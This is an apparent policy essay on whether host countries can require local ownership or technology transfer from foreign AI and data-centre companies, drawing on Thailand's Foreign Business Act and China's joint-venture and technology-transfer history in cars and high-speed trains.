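# Ownership and technology-transfer conditions on access to frontier AI: what Thailand's and China's rules can and cannot teach

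## How a country makes foreign access conditional

Governments often let a foreign company sell to their consumers or build on their land only if it takes a local partner, trains local staff or shares its technology. Thailand reserves many lines of business for majority Thai-owned companies. For decades, China opened selected industries to foreigners only through joint ventures, which a foreign firm and a local partner own together, and expected the local partner to learn the business from the foreign firm.

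American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and most other countries are customers. A customer country's government may wonder whether it could require foreign AI companies to share ownership or skills in return for entry, as Thailand and China did in other industries. It would be acting as a host country, the country in which a foreign company wants to sell, build or operate. Terms can also be set by a supplier country, whose companies make the chips or models and whose government can restrict their export. The United States, for example, already requires companies to get an export licence from the government before sending certain AI chips abroad.

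### The four parts of a condition

Every condition on foreign access has four parts: something the foreigner wants, something the state demands in return, a way for knowledge to reach local people, and a means of enforcement. If any one of them is weak, the rule can fail.

Companies that build AI data centres want above all to start early, whereas a carmaker may want customers or cheap labour. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. For a site in the United States worth about $10 billion over its life, a year's delay cost $543 million, while a doubling of the electricity price cost $441 million. The model rests on public data and contestable assumptions, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar figures. Still, a government that can issue permits and connect a site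 to the grid a year sooner has something valuable to trade, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such governments to have considerable freedom to set terms. But a company will go elsewhere if a demand costs it more than the year is worth, and it may do so over a smaller demand if a neighbouring country offers the same speed without conditions.

A performance requirement is any duty that a state puts on an investor beyond obeying the general law, such as hiring locally or buying from local suppliers. A majority-ownership rule requires locals to hold more than half of a company's shares, hence the shorthand "51 per cent". A technology-transfer mandate requires the investor to share know-how. It need not appear in any statute, since an official who controls a permit can make the expectation clear in a meeting. Officials can easily count shares and trainees, but it is much harder for them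 to check whether the trainees learned anything the company wanted to keep to itself.

Whether local firms learn depends on how the knowledge is passed on. Some knowledge is in documents, such as blueprints or source code, and a contract can list those. Much of the rest is tacit know-how, which people acquire by doing the work and documents can't convey. An engineer who has fixed a dozen failing production runs knows things that the manual omits, and takes that knowledge to the next employer. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge reaches local firms without anyone having sold it to them. A rule that requires a share of ownership but doesn't specify who will work together leaves all of this to chance.

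To enforce its conditions, a state needs a way to monitor the company and a way to penalize it for breaking the terms. Before entry, the state can refuse the permit. Afterwards, it can fine or close the company, which has a lot to lose once it has built a factory. Foreigners usually evade ownership rules through a nominee, a local person or firm that holds shares on paper while the foreigner keeps control. The share register then appears to comply with the rule, so an inspector has to find out who gives the nominee instructions.

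### Control of a company and possession of its technology

Local owners with 51 per cent of the shares can normally appoint most of the directors and collect 51 per cent of the dividends, though a shareholders' agreement may limit that power. Owning the shares does not give them the technical knowledge to design an engine.

In AI, the gap between local ownership and local learning can be very wide. Suppose a foreign developer sets up a local company in which locals hold 51 per cent. The company signs up and bills customers, and forwards every request to the developer's computers abroad. The local majority can dismiss the chief executive, but if the developer ends the supply contract, the company is left with an office and a customer list. Now suppose a foreign firm wholly owns a local laboratory that employs two hundred local engineers and loses thirty of them each year to nearby companies.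 Locals learn a great deal there, although they have no control over the laboratory.

Physical infrastructure does not close the gap by itself. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, along with their known operators. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 per cent. Domestic operators accounted for 11 per cent of the value across all projects. These estimates are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, public information on Chinese sites is thin, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total.

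The operator's nationality matters because international law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. A foreign government may therefore have legal authority over the operator of a facility on the host country's soil. Richardson and colleagues add that claiming jurisdiction does not by itself give a government control, which also depends on its power to enforce its orders and on the company's willingness to cooperate. The same limits apply to the host's own claims of jurisdiction.

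### Compute, weights and access

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house them. (The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* uses a broader definition that includes any large-scale storage, processing and transfer of data.) The World Bank put the price of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $30,000 to $40,000, and a large AI data centre can cost billions of dollars. Most organisations instead rent compute from cloud companies and pay by use.

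Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting a vast set of numbers until the model's predictions fit the data. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without help from the company that trained it. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and their developers mostly keep the weights private.

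Customers of those developers get remote access instead. A user types a question, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API). The developer's chips run the model and send back only the answer, so the weights stay with the developer. The developer can record what each customer does, set limits and cut the customer off. Remote access to chips works similarly, except that customers may run their own model on the rented hardware.

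An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The United Nations panel says such a model lets a country keep sensitive data at home and lets local developers adapt it to a regional language, and that the producer cannot take it back. Open weights also create safety risks, because the producer cannot see misuse or intervene, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

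A country that has a model's weights may still not know how to make them. In its comparison of model types, the panel notes that outsiders can adapt an open-weight model but cannot reproduce it, since they lack the training data and other ingredients. A host country also doesn't need to trade anything for a model that is free to download, so a condition is worth imposing only where it brings something better, such as a stronger model, scarce chips or the skill to build the next system.

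### Two directions

When a foreign AI company wants to sell to hospitals and ministries, or to build a data centre, the host country can ask for local shareholders, training or a copy of the weights on local machines. Rich countries set such conditions too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers with different standards of European ownership and localisation, and aims to keep non-European cloud providers away from sensitive work.

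In the supplier's version, foreigners want the chips or models, and the supplier country or the company itself sets the terms. The supplier seldom needs shares and is more likely to ask for secure buildings, no resale to a rival state, and compliance with safety rules. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe how a leading AI state could draw other countries into international agreements by tying access to safety protocols. They also warn that a powerful state could use such conditions to push weaker ones into policies against their own interests.

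A host country wants know-how to spread, and a well-designed condition provides a route for that. A supplier usually wants to prevent that spread, and many of its terms exist to block the route. Enforcement also differs, because a supplier that provides only remote access can end it from abroad. If it has shipped chips, it can refuse further shipments but cannot easily recover the chips already delivered. Both sets of terms can apply to a single data centre, where the host may require a local partner while the supplier requires that the partner have no access to the chips.

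### Why poorer countries are interested

AI compute is concentrated in very few places. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, put the American share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72 per cent in October 2026, and China's at about 10 per cent, including chips China makes itself. The United Nations panel, which counted only the 500 largest known computing clusters of 2025, gave 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 10 per cent for everyone else. The difference in what they measured probably explains the gap on China, but both found that the rest of the world has only a small share.

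Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes compute rented abroad and smuggled chips. A separate, very uncertain Epoch AI estimate suggests that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute.

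One company often owns the AI chips that another uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models, rent almost all their compute. The location of a machine also does not determine who benefits from it, because customers can reach many of these systems from anywhere, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. A government that attracts a data centre gets the location and perhaps some tax revenue, but it still has to negotiate for ownership and for the right to use the chips.

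Low- and middle-income countries other than China have 65 per cent of the world's people and produce 19 per cent of its output, but the World Bank found that they host only 1 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers. That list covers scientific machines as well as AI systems, and the bank calls its figures indicative. People in these countries nevertheless use AI heavily. More than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

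These governments worry that their countries use AI heavily but own little of it. The United Nations panel warns that countries which rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. It adds that dominant suppliers can charge high prices, and that a shift of income from workers to the owners of AI would hurt countries that depend on taxing wages. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) sets out an alternative path for low- and lower-middle-income countries, from adopting foreign systems to adapting them and eventually helping to create new ones. Different conditions on access serve different goals. Shares in a profitable local company bring in money, and a supply contract with guarantees makes access safer, but only training and real work on the systems move a country along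 the path from adoption to creation.

Conditions also look cheap, because a duty on a foreign investor does not show up in the government's budget. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt leaves many developing countries little room for costly AI programmes. But conditions still have a cost, since the company may raise its prices or build in another country.

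That risk is serious for a host whose main attraction is cheap electricity. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in compute across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Modest friction over regulation, finance or trust can wipe out the saving from cheap power. Demanding shares or technology adds friction, so a country that offers only cheap power can ask for very little. A country with a large home market, or one that can provide a grid connection a year sooner than its competitors, could ask for much more.

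## Thailand's majority-ownership rule and its exemptions

Thailand's majority-ownership rule comes from the Foreign Business Act of 1999. The Act restricts a long list of activities for companies that count as foreign, but most of these activities are allowed with a licence, and large groups of foreign companies are exempt from needing one. The Act has no general requirement that foreigners take a Thai partner.

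### The 1999 Act and its three lists

Thailand passed its first law on foreign investment in 1972, after a backlash against the growing number of foreign businesses. The decree, known as Announcement No. 281, imposed strict barriers on majority-foreign companies in every sector, including manufacturing. *Improving Thailand's foreign investment regime*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the decree's aim as openly protective, because Thai technology could not yet compete. The 1999 Act repealed the decree and opened most of manufacturing but kept most of the restrictions on services.

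Thailand's majority-ownership rule depends on who counts as a "foreigner". In Siam Legal's English text of the statute, *Foreign Business Act, B.E. 2542 (1999)* (1999), the word covers a person without Thai nationality, a company registered abroad, and a company registered in Thailand in which foreigners hold at least half of the capital. A company whose capital is split equally between Thais and foreigners is therefore foreign. If Thais hold 51 per cent of the capital, the company is Thai and needs no permission under the Act, regardless of who holds the votes.

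The Act sorts restricted businesses into three lists. List 1 closes nine activities to foreigners, including rice farming, land trading and the press. List 2 covers national security, culture and natural resources, including firearms, domestic transport, Thai silk and mining. A foreign company needs cabinet approval to enter these businesses, and foreigners can never hold more than 75 per cent of its shares.

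List 3 is the longest and the most important for business. Its title describes activities in which Thais "are not ready to compete with foreigners", and they include accounting, law, engineering, construction, advertising and hotels. The list also covers small shops, but not a foreign retailer with 100 million baht of capital (about $3 million). The last entry is "other services". The Thailand Board of Investment, in its guide *Obtaining Foreign Business License/Certificate*, calls this a catch-all because a foreign company needs permission to provide any service not named elsewhere. Officials also place factories that make goods to another company's order under this heading. The lists don't name cloud computing or access to AI models, so these fall into the catch-all too.

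### A licence for a foreign majority

A foreign company that wants to run a List 3 business without a Thai majority can apply for a licence from the Department of Business Development, the part of the Commerce Ministry that administers the Act. The law sets no ceiling on the foreign share of a List 3 business, so a licence can allow 100 per cent foreign ownership. The department has 60 days to decide and must give written reasons if it refuses.

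Section 5 of the Act requires officials deciding on a licence to weigh the effects on national security, economic development, consumer protection, employment, technology transfer and research, among other things. The Board of Investment, which seeks to attract foreign investors, considers technology transfer and research "probably the most important" of these criteria. Section 18 lets the minister issue regulations that bind licence holders on "technology or property", as well as on their capital, their debts and the number of directors who live in Thailand. Technology transfer can therefore also be a condition for keeping a licence.

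The accepted methods vary a great deal in what they ask of a company. Keratisuthisathorn (2019), a lawyer in Bangkok, in *Foreign Business License/Certificate*, gives these:

- a contract to transfer the technology
- Thai staff taking part in a research project, or in developing a new product or service
- the appointment of Thais to replace foreign staff
- support from foreign experts, or training in the company's home country
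- support for a Thai university or similar institution
- training courses and other activities

Replacing a foreign engineer with a Thai one puts a local person in the job where tacit know-how builds up. The department also accepts seminars, which cost much less and transfer much less knowledge. Under ministry guidance from 2004, "technology" includes administration, management and marketing, so a company can comply by teaching its Thai staff how it runs a sales campaign. The technology must be relevant to the business, and its owner must have authorised the transfer, so a Thai subsidiary cannot promise its parent's source code unless the parent agrees.

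Enforcement relies mostly on paperwork. After a licence holder's first year, an official requests in writing documents showing that the company has carried out its transfer plan. According to the Department of Business Development's 2025 annual report, *Foreign Business under the Foreign Business Act B.E. 2542 (1999)*, inspectors checked 384 companies that year and found 229 in full compliance. Another 35 failed to supply the documents, which is punishable by a fine of up to 5,000 baht, or about $150.

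The department can also suspend a business or revoke its licence, which would hurt far more than the fine, but it almost never does. Keratisuthisathorn counts three revocations among the 11,312 licences and certificates that Thailand issued between March 2000 and November 2018, all for representative offices. Licences also run indefinitely, so there is no renewal at which a company must show what it has taught.

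The licence also looks easy to get. In 2025 the department approved 291 of 299 applications. That figure probably makes the process look easier than it is, because an official must first accept the file as complete, and the Board of Investment warns that the legal deadline for a decision starts only then. Companies with a weak case may never be counted.

### Entry by exemption

Most foreign-majority companies that need permission obtain a certificate instead of going through the licence procedure. The department issues certificates more or less automatically to companies that qualify for an exemption. The 2025 approvals divide as follows.

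| Route | Approvals in 2025 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Licence under the Act | 291 | 27% |
| Certificate for a company promoted by the Board of Investment | 527 | 49% |
| Certificate for a company authorised under the industrial-estate law | 136 | 13% |
| Certificate under a treaty | 124 | 12% |
| Total | 1,078 | 100% |

Nearly three-quarters of the approvals were therefore exemptions, up from 54 per cent between 2000 and late 2019, by the OECD's count. The table covers only foreign-majority firms entering businesses that the Act restricts. It leaves out foreigners who accepted a Thai majority, since their companies need no permission, so it does not show how many investors chose a Thai partner instead.

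Investment promotion is the largest exemption. The Board of Investment selects projects that fit government policy, and a promoted company can then run a List 2 or List 3 business without the licence. The OECD estimates that if its index of investment restrictions took these exemptions fully into account, Thailand would score about the same as Laos. The state can still attach conditions to the promotion, such as the training duties it set for data centres in 2026, but the investor bargains with an agency whose job is to attract investment rather than with the Commerce Ministry.

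AI investment seems to follow this route. In 2025 the department approved 117 companies in AI, cloud services and data centres, with investment of more than 103 billion baht, or about $3 billion. All 291 licence holders together declared only 14 billion baht of capital. If the department measured both sums in the same way, at least six-sevenths of the AI money must have come in through exemptions. The "AI" label is broad and covers even shops that sell smart appliances. The cloud and data-centre companies, about fifteen of the 117, accounted for more than 65 billion baht.

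American companies have a separate exemption under a treaty that Thailand and the United States signed in 1966 and that took effect in 1968. Article IV of the *Treaty of amity and economic relations* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1968) gives each country's companies national treatment when they set up or buy businesses in the other. An American company can therefore own all of a Thai subsidiary wherever a Thai company could, and the same article gives it the right to control and manage what it owns. Thailand kept the right to limit American ownership in communications, transport, fiduciary services, deposit banking, land and natural resources, and domestic trade in local farm products.

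All 124 treaty certificates in 2025 went to Americans. Thailand's agreements with Australia, Japan and its South-East Asian neighbours also include provisions on services, but investors have rarely used them to avoid the Act's restrictions.

Under Article XII, Thailand may deny the treaty's benefits to a company in which people from a third country have the controlling interest, directly or indirectly. If a Chinese group set up a Delaware company to apply for those benefits, Thailand could refuse once it traced the owners.

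### Companies that are Thai on paper

A foreign investor without an exemption or a licence can still control a company that is legally Thai. The definition is based on capital, not votes, so the Thai side can hold 51 preference shares with one vote each while the foreigner holds 49 ordinary shares with ten votes each. The foreigner then has 490 of the 541 votes, or about 91 per cent. The Thai shareholders get a fixed dividend and are paid first. When the OECD reviewed the practice, nobody had challenged it in court.

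Layers of companies have a similar effect on profits. Suppose a foreigner owns 49 per cent of an operating company and 49 per cent of the Thai holding company that owns the rest. The holding company counts as Thai, so its entire 51 per cent does too. The foreigner's real stake is 49 per cent plus 49 per cent of that 51 per cent, or about 74 per cent.

In 2007 the Commerce Ministry drafted a bill to close such gaps, but opposition from foreign investors stopped it. The ministry is now trying again. The Nation's *Thai Government to Reform Foreign Business Act to Combat "Proxy" Investment* (2026) reported in April that officials were reviewing the whole Act, focusing particularly on companies that own each other in a circle.

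Nominee arrangements, by contrast, are illegal. The nominee and the foreigner each risk up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million baht (about $29,000). That risk was small for most of the time the Act has been in force. Keratisuthisathorn's figures show six violators for nominee arrangements in its first 18 years.

Official searches also found very few cases, probably because the searches missed many of them. In 2025 the Department of Business Development wrote to the directors and shareholders of 777 companies in high-risk sectors to ask for explanations. It cleared 401. In six companies, Thai shareholders admitted that foreigners had paid for their shares. The other 370 had not replied, could not be found, had closed or still owed documents. Letters are unlikely to catch people who have arranged their papers in advance, so six is a minimum.

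The government tightened the rules in 2026 with a registration order dated 16 March and in force since 1 April. The order applies when a company whose authorised directors were all Thai appoints a foreign one, and to certain changes in partnerships. The director must then confirm in writing that every shareholder has actually paid for their shares and that none is a nominee, according to the legal publisher Chambers (2026). A false statement may itself be a crime, so prosecutors may have less to prove about who controls the business.

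Checks on bank statements and the source of shareholders' money followed on 1 August. Rattanarojmongkol (2026) reports in the newsletter *Weekly Insight #47* that over the next three months, registrations that the department considers a nominee risk fell by 77 per cent from a year earlier, to 643. Some would-be registrants may have given up, and others may have found a structure that the screening does not flag. In October the prime minister ordered a separate crackdown on 1,397 entities suspected of holding land for foreigners (Thailand Business News, *Thai PM Orders Nationwide Crackdown on Illegal Nominee Land Holdings*, 2026).

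On 18 November 2026 a Bangkok court convicted the Thai affiliate of a Chinese state-owned builder, China Railway No. 10, of using nominees to hide its foreign ownership. The court fined the company 1 million baht and ordered it to stop operating. It also sentenced the Chinese director to three years in prison and convicted three Thai shareholders (ABC News, *A Chinese executive is convicted in a case linked to a Bangkok building collapse*, 2026). The defendants can appeal. The company had been building an office tower that collapsed in an earthquake in March 2025, killing at least 92 people. Its ownership drew attention only after the collapse, so the case is weak evidence that a quieter company would face the same treatment.

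A Thai senator has proposed removing the motive for using nominees, rather than policing them more strictly, by letting foreigners own businesses outright (Wong, 2026, *Senator Backs 100% Foreign Ownership to Curb Corruption*).

### Protection and its price

The argument for the Act is that a young Thai engineering or accounting firm needs protection while it gains experience, because it cannot yet survive against a multinational that has more experience and more money. The Act requires a commission to review the lists every year so that the state can open a line of business to foreigners once Thai firms are ready. Commerce Ministry officials add that screening steers foreign capital towards projects that bring jobs, research and technology.

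This works only if protected firms improve and the protection then ends. The OECD notes that some service industries have been protected for almost 50 years, and it found no published study of how they used the protection. Three Thai business associations sit on the reviewing commission, so domestic firms have a voice in deciding when their own protection should end. Consumers' groups and foreign chambers of commerce have no seats on it.

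The reviews have led to exemptions, but slowly. In 2019 the commission picked four activities to open: telecoms services by companies without their own network, corporate treasury centres, some aircraft maintenance, and advanced software development. The first two became exempt on 28 August 2026, when the government published a regulation described in *Thailand Opens Certain Services and Other Activities to Foreign Business* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The regulation does not cover software development, but it also exempts petroleum drilling, some financial services, and the administrative, personnel and IT services that companies provide within their own group.

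The legal process for opening aircraft maintenance to foreign firms was still under way when the department wrote its 2025 report. One of the commission's reasons for opening the business was that foreign entry would help transfer technology. This reasoning complicates the case for ownership limits as a way to transfer technology, because the commission expects more learning from admitting foreign firms than from excluding them where Thai firms are too few to meet demand.

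The OECD has tried to estimate how much foreign investment the restrictions deter. Its index scores each country's rules from 0 (open) to 1 (closed) across 22 sectors. Earlier OECD research, using investment between 60 countries from 1997 to 2012, found that a 10 per cent lower score was associated with about 2.1 per cent more foreign investment on average. Applying that average to Thailand, the OECD calculated that the stock of foreign investment would be 25 per cent higher if Thai rules were as open as the median country's, and 80 per cent higher if they were as open as those of the country at the 25th percentile, where only a quarter of countries are more open.

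The upper figure calls for caution because, if the same relation holds for large changes, even the 25 per cent gain would require Thailand to remove roughly two-thirds of its measured restrictions. The index also ignores the promotion exemptions that many investors already use, so repealing a rule would change less in practice than on paper. A larger stock of investment would not necessarily mean that local firms learn more. The OECD's other objection, which doesn't depend on the simulation, is that restrictions let protected service firms charge Thai manufacturers and consumers more.

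### An American AI company in Thailand

A California developer that sells access to its model over the internet and has no office in Thailand is a foreigner under the Act. But the Act regulates businesses that foreigners operate within Thailand, and it is at least doubtful that selling from abroad counts. The usual sanctions would also be hard to apply, because the company has no Thai licence to revoke, no local director to prosecute and no premises to close.

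If the same developer opens a Thai subsidiary to sell to banks and hospitals, the subsidiary provides a service, so the List 3 catch-all applies. The August 2026 exemption for IT services does not apply, because it covers only work for companies in the same group. Under the treaty, however, the developer can own 100 per cent of the subsidiary and obtain a certificate without offering the technology plan required of a licence applicant.

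The treaty still lets Thailand restrict communications, and a separate telecoms law caps foreign investors at 49 per cent of the votes in a company with its own network. Because the cap applies to votes, investors can't use preference shares to avoid it. Selling computing or access to a model looks more like the computer services that the department puts under List 3 than communications, but the cap would apply to a cloud company that wanted to own a Thai telecoms network. If a company holds its Thai business through an affiliate in Singapore, that affiliate may not count as an American company under the treaty.

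Promotion by the Board of Investment can also exempt a data centre from the majority-ownership rule. Promotion is open to companies of every nationality. Chinese companies, which cannot invoke the Treaty of Amity, received more promotion and industrial-estate certificates in 2025 than companies from any other country. Land law generally bars majority-foreign companies from owning the site, but they can lease one for up to 50 years and renew the lease.

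So the majority-ownership rule hardly binds an American cloud or AI company. If Thailand wanted shares or skills from one, it would do better to negotiate over promotion, permits and government contracts. It already favours majority Thai-owned companies in government contracts. These companies can place their inventions on an official innovation list, and government agencies must buy up to 30 per cent of their needs for the listed products from them. An American developer may therefore want a local partner to sell to the government, though it can enter Thailand without one.

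## How China traded market access for technology

From 1994 until 2018, a foreign company that wanted to build cars for Chinese buyers needed a Chinese partner with at least half the shares. Chinese officials called the policy "exchanging the market for technology". Foreign carmakers had no way to avoid the partner requirement, whereas American companies can enter most Thai industries without a local partner.

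### From the 1979 law to the negative list

China's legislature passed the Law on Chinese-Foreign Equity Joint Ventures in July 1979. Unlike Thailand's rules, it set a minimum foreign share, generally 25 per cent, and no maximum. The Chinese side appointed the chairman until a 1990 amendment removed that privilege. Foreigners could contribute technology or equipment instead of cash, but these had to be advanced and suited to China's needs. A partner who knowingly supplied outdated equipment owed compensation.

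Officials had to approve every joint-venture contract, so they could object to its technology terms while the foreign company was still waiting for permission. Regulations from 1983 generally limited technology contracts with joint ventures to ten years, after which the ventures could keep using the technology.

A 1986 law allowed wholly foreign-owned companies if they used advanced technology or exported most of their output. In 1995 the government began publishing a catalogue that classed industries as encouraged, restricted or prohibited, and required a joint venture or a Chinese majority in some of them. Because the ownership caps came from these industry policies and not from the 1979 law, the government could tighten or lift them one industry at a time.

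China removed most of its restrictions on foreign investment through a "negative list", which Shanghai tried out in 2013 and the whole country adopted in 2018. Foreign investors can enter any industry that is not on the list on the same terms as Chinese companies. The Foreign Investment Law replaced the 1979 joint venture law on 1 January 2020, and the list that took effect in November 2024 dropped the last restrictions on manufacturing.

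### Cars

American Motors agreed in 1983 to build Jeeps with a partner in Beijing, and Volkswagen took half of a Shanghai venture a year later. The government's 1994 Automotive Industry Policy set terms for such ventures. Foreigners could hold no more than 50 per cent of a company that assembled vehicles, and each foreign carmaker could have at most two joint ventures for the same type of vehicle. New ventures had to have their own research and development unit. Duties on imported parts fell as a car's local content passed 40, 60 and 80 per cent, so the foreign partner had a reason to bring Chinese parts makers up to its standards.

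Foreign companies accepted these terms because they had few other ways to reach Chinese buyers. In the late 1990s import duties on finished cars were still 80 to 100 per cent.

The state also influenced the choice of partner. In the mid-1990s Ford and General Motors competed for a venture with Shanghai Automotive Industry Corporation (SAIC), which the city government owned. General Motors won, and in 1997 it and SAIC agreed on a project worth about $1.5 billion. They also set up a jointly owned engineering centre, where Chinese engineers worked on adapting and designing cars. SAIC was already Volkswagen's partner, so it could learn from two competitors at once, and General Motors had to assume that what it taught SAIC might help a rival.

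Foreign carmakers could obey the rules and still hold back their best technology. Volkswagen launched the Santana in Europe in 1981, and its Shanghai venture kept building a version of it until 2012. The cap on foreign ownership gave the Chinese partner a say in such decisions, but the partner was profiting well from the old model and had little reason to press for a new one.

China gave up explicit local-content rules when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its 2004 car policy kept the 50 per cent cap and required anyone founding a new car company to invest at least 500 million yuan (about $60 million at the time) in a research unit.

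In April 2018 the government announced that it would lift the cap for electric vehicles that year, for commercial vehicles in 2020 and for all other passenger cars in 2022. Tesla agreed within months to build a wholly owned factory in Shanghai and delivered the first cars from it at the end of 2019. BMW paid about €3.7 billion in 2022 to raise its share of its main Chinese venture from 50 to 75 per cent. Most other foreign carmakers kept their partners, who by then owned a half share in the factories and had useful ties with local governments.

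### High-speed trains

The state controlled entry to the car market, but millions of drivers decided which cars to buy. High-speed trains had a single customer, the Ministry of Railways, which could write its demands for technology into the purchase contract.

In 2004 the railway ministry invited bids for 140 trains that could run at 200 kilometres an hour. Only manufacturers based in China could bid, and each needed a foreign partner that had proven technology and had agreed to transfer its designs. The ministry ran most of the negotiations through two state-owned train builders, so Alstom, Bombardier, Kawasaki and Siemens had to compete with one another, and the Chinese builders did not bid up the price of foreign help.

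Alstom and a group led by Kawasaki each won orders for 60 trains, and an existing Bombardier joint venture in China won an order for 20. Kawasaki's order let its Chinese partner learn in steps. The Japanese side delivered three finished trains and six in kit form, and the partner built the other 51. According to Chinese press accounts, the ministry tested whether the Chinese builders had mastered the technology before it paid the foreign supplier. If those accounts are right, the supplier had a financial reason to teach well, which an ownership cap does not provide.

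Siemens held out for better terms in 2004 and won no orders. A year later it accepted an order for 60 faster trains, and a Chinese partner built all but three of them. According to the same press accounts, Siemens first asked for a technology fee of €390 million and later settled for €80 million. The figures reflect the buyer's version, but they fit the ministry's bargaining position, since it had three other suppliers and a huge rail network still to build.

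The two sides later disagreed about what the contracts covered. In 2011, Kawasaki's former partner sought foreign patents on a faster train, and Kawasaki objected that the design drew on Kawasaki technology. The ministry replied that Chinese engineers had developed a new and better train. A contract can list the drawings to be handed over, but it is much harder to settle in advance who owns what engineers build after studying them.

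### Written rules and unwritten pressure

Besides the ownership caps and research duties, China's written rules included regulations on technology imports, in force from January 2002, that restricted the terms a foreign company could put in a licence. If a third party sued the Chinese user for infringing a patent by using the licensed technology, the foreign licensor was liable. Improvements belonged to whoever made them, so the licensor could not reserve ownership of its licensee's improvements. It also could not forbid the licensee to improve the technology. Two Chinese companies, by contrast, could negotiate liability and the ownership of improvements.

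The unwritten pressure depended on officials with discretion and on partners who knew the foreign company needed them. Suppose a chemical company applied for a permit and an expert panel asked for its exact formula. The company could refuse, but it might then wait indefinitely for the permit. A joint-venture partner could also ask for designs the contract did not cover, knowing that the foreign company could not legally continue alone. Neither request would leave much written evidence.

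Some written rules pushed foreign companies to transfer technology without mentioning a transfer. In 2017 China required every maker of electric vehicles, Chinese or foreign, to show that it had mastered the technology for developing and producing them. At the time, a foreign carmaker could enter the market only through a joint venture, and the venture itself had to have the technology. Together, the two rules in effect required foreign carmakers to transfer technology to their joint ventures.

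### The dispute of 2018

The Office of the United States Trade Representative investigated these practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unreasonable. In March 2018 it reported that China used ownership limits and approvals to pressure American companies to transfer technology, and that the import regulations stopped them from licensing it on market terms. It also accused China of directing companies to buy American technology firms and of supporting the theft of trade secrets through hacking. The United States based its first tariffs of the trade war on these findings.

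The evidence for the ownership limits and licensing rules came largely from published Chinese laws. American officials relied on hearings, confidential interviews and business surveys for evidence of unwritten pressure to transfer technology. In a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, 19 per cent of responding companies said they had been asked to transfer technology. Of those, 33 per cent had been asked by a central-government body and 25 per cent by a local one. In the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's 2019 survey, 20 per cent of members felt compelled to transfer technology to keep market access, twice the share of two years earlier.

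These surveys show that the pressure was real for a sizeable minority, but they measure its extent poorly. Only members of business associations answered, and "felt compelled" can describe anything from an official's threat to a tough negotiation with a customer. Some companies may have exaggerated to win political support, and others probably kept quiet for fear of losing business in China.

The Chinese government replied in white papers in 2018 and 2019 that no Chinese law forced foreigners to transfer technology, and that companies had signed contracts freely and earned large profits from them. It also pointed out that China paid foreigners $28.6 billion in royalties and licence fees in 2017, so it had paid for much of the technology.

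Both governments had a point, because a company can willingly give up technology in exchange for market access that only the state made scarce. General Motors was free to stay out of China, and it presumably expected the venture to be worth more than the technology it gave up. But without the ownership cap, it could have entered alone and kept that technology. Every condition on market access involves the same kind of exchange, so a company's agreement does not show whether the condition was fair. The legal complaint was stronger than the moral one, because China had promised, when it joined the World Trade Organization, not to make investment approvals depend on technology transfer.

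### The 2019 reforms and practice since

In March 2019 the government deleted the disputed clauses on liability, improvements and restrictive terms from the import regulations. It also repealed the ten-year limit on technology contracts with joint ventures and the venture's automatic right to keep using the technology after the contract expired. Foreign licensors can now negotiate these points. But China's general contract law still voids agreements that "illegally monopolise" technology, and courts can apply this to a clause that stops a licensee from improving the technology.

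The legislature passed the Foreign Investment Law the same month. Article 22 forbids government bodies and their staff from forcing technology transfer by administrative means. The implementing regulations bar officials from using licences, inspections or penalties to force a transfer, even in disguised form.

The ban covers officials who use administrative powers. It does not clearly cover a state-owned company that asks its foreign business partner for designs, or a public hospital that prefers suppliers that produce locally. A foreign company with a complaint must also take it to a government whose permits it will need again.

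The evidence that China changed its rules is stronger than the evidence that it changed its practices. Ending ownership caps in manufacturing removed a major source of the local partner's bargaining power, and Tesla's factory shows that the change had practical effects. But the United States Trade Representative concluded in a 2024 review that China had kept many of the practices at issue and had become more aggressive in some of them, particularly hacking. The review also served to decide whether American tariffs should stay, so the office was not neutral. Neither government has published a count of forced transfers before and after the law.

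Technology has also begun to flow from Chinese companies to foreign ones. In 2023 Volkswagen agreed to pay about $700 million for roughly 5 per cent of Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, and to develop cars with it for the Chinese market.

### The European Union's proposal

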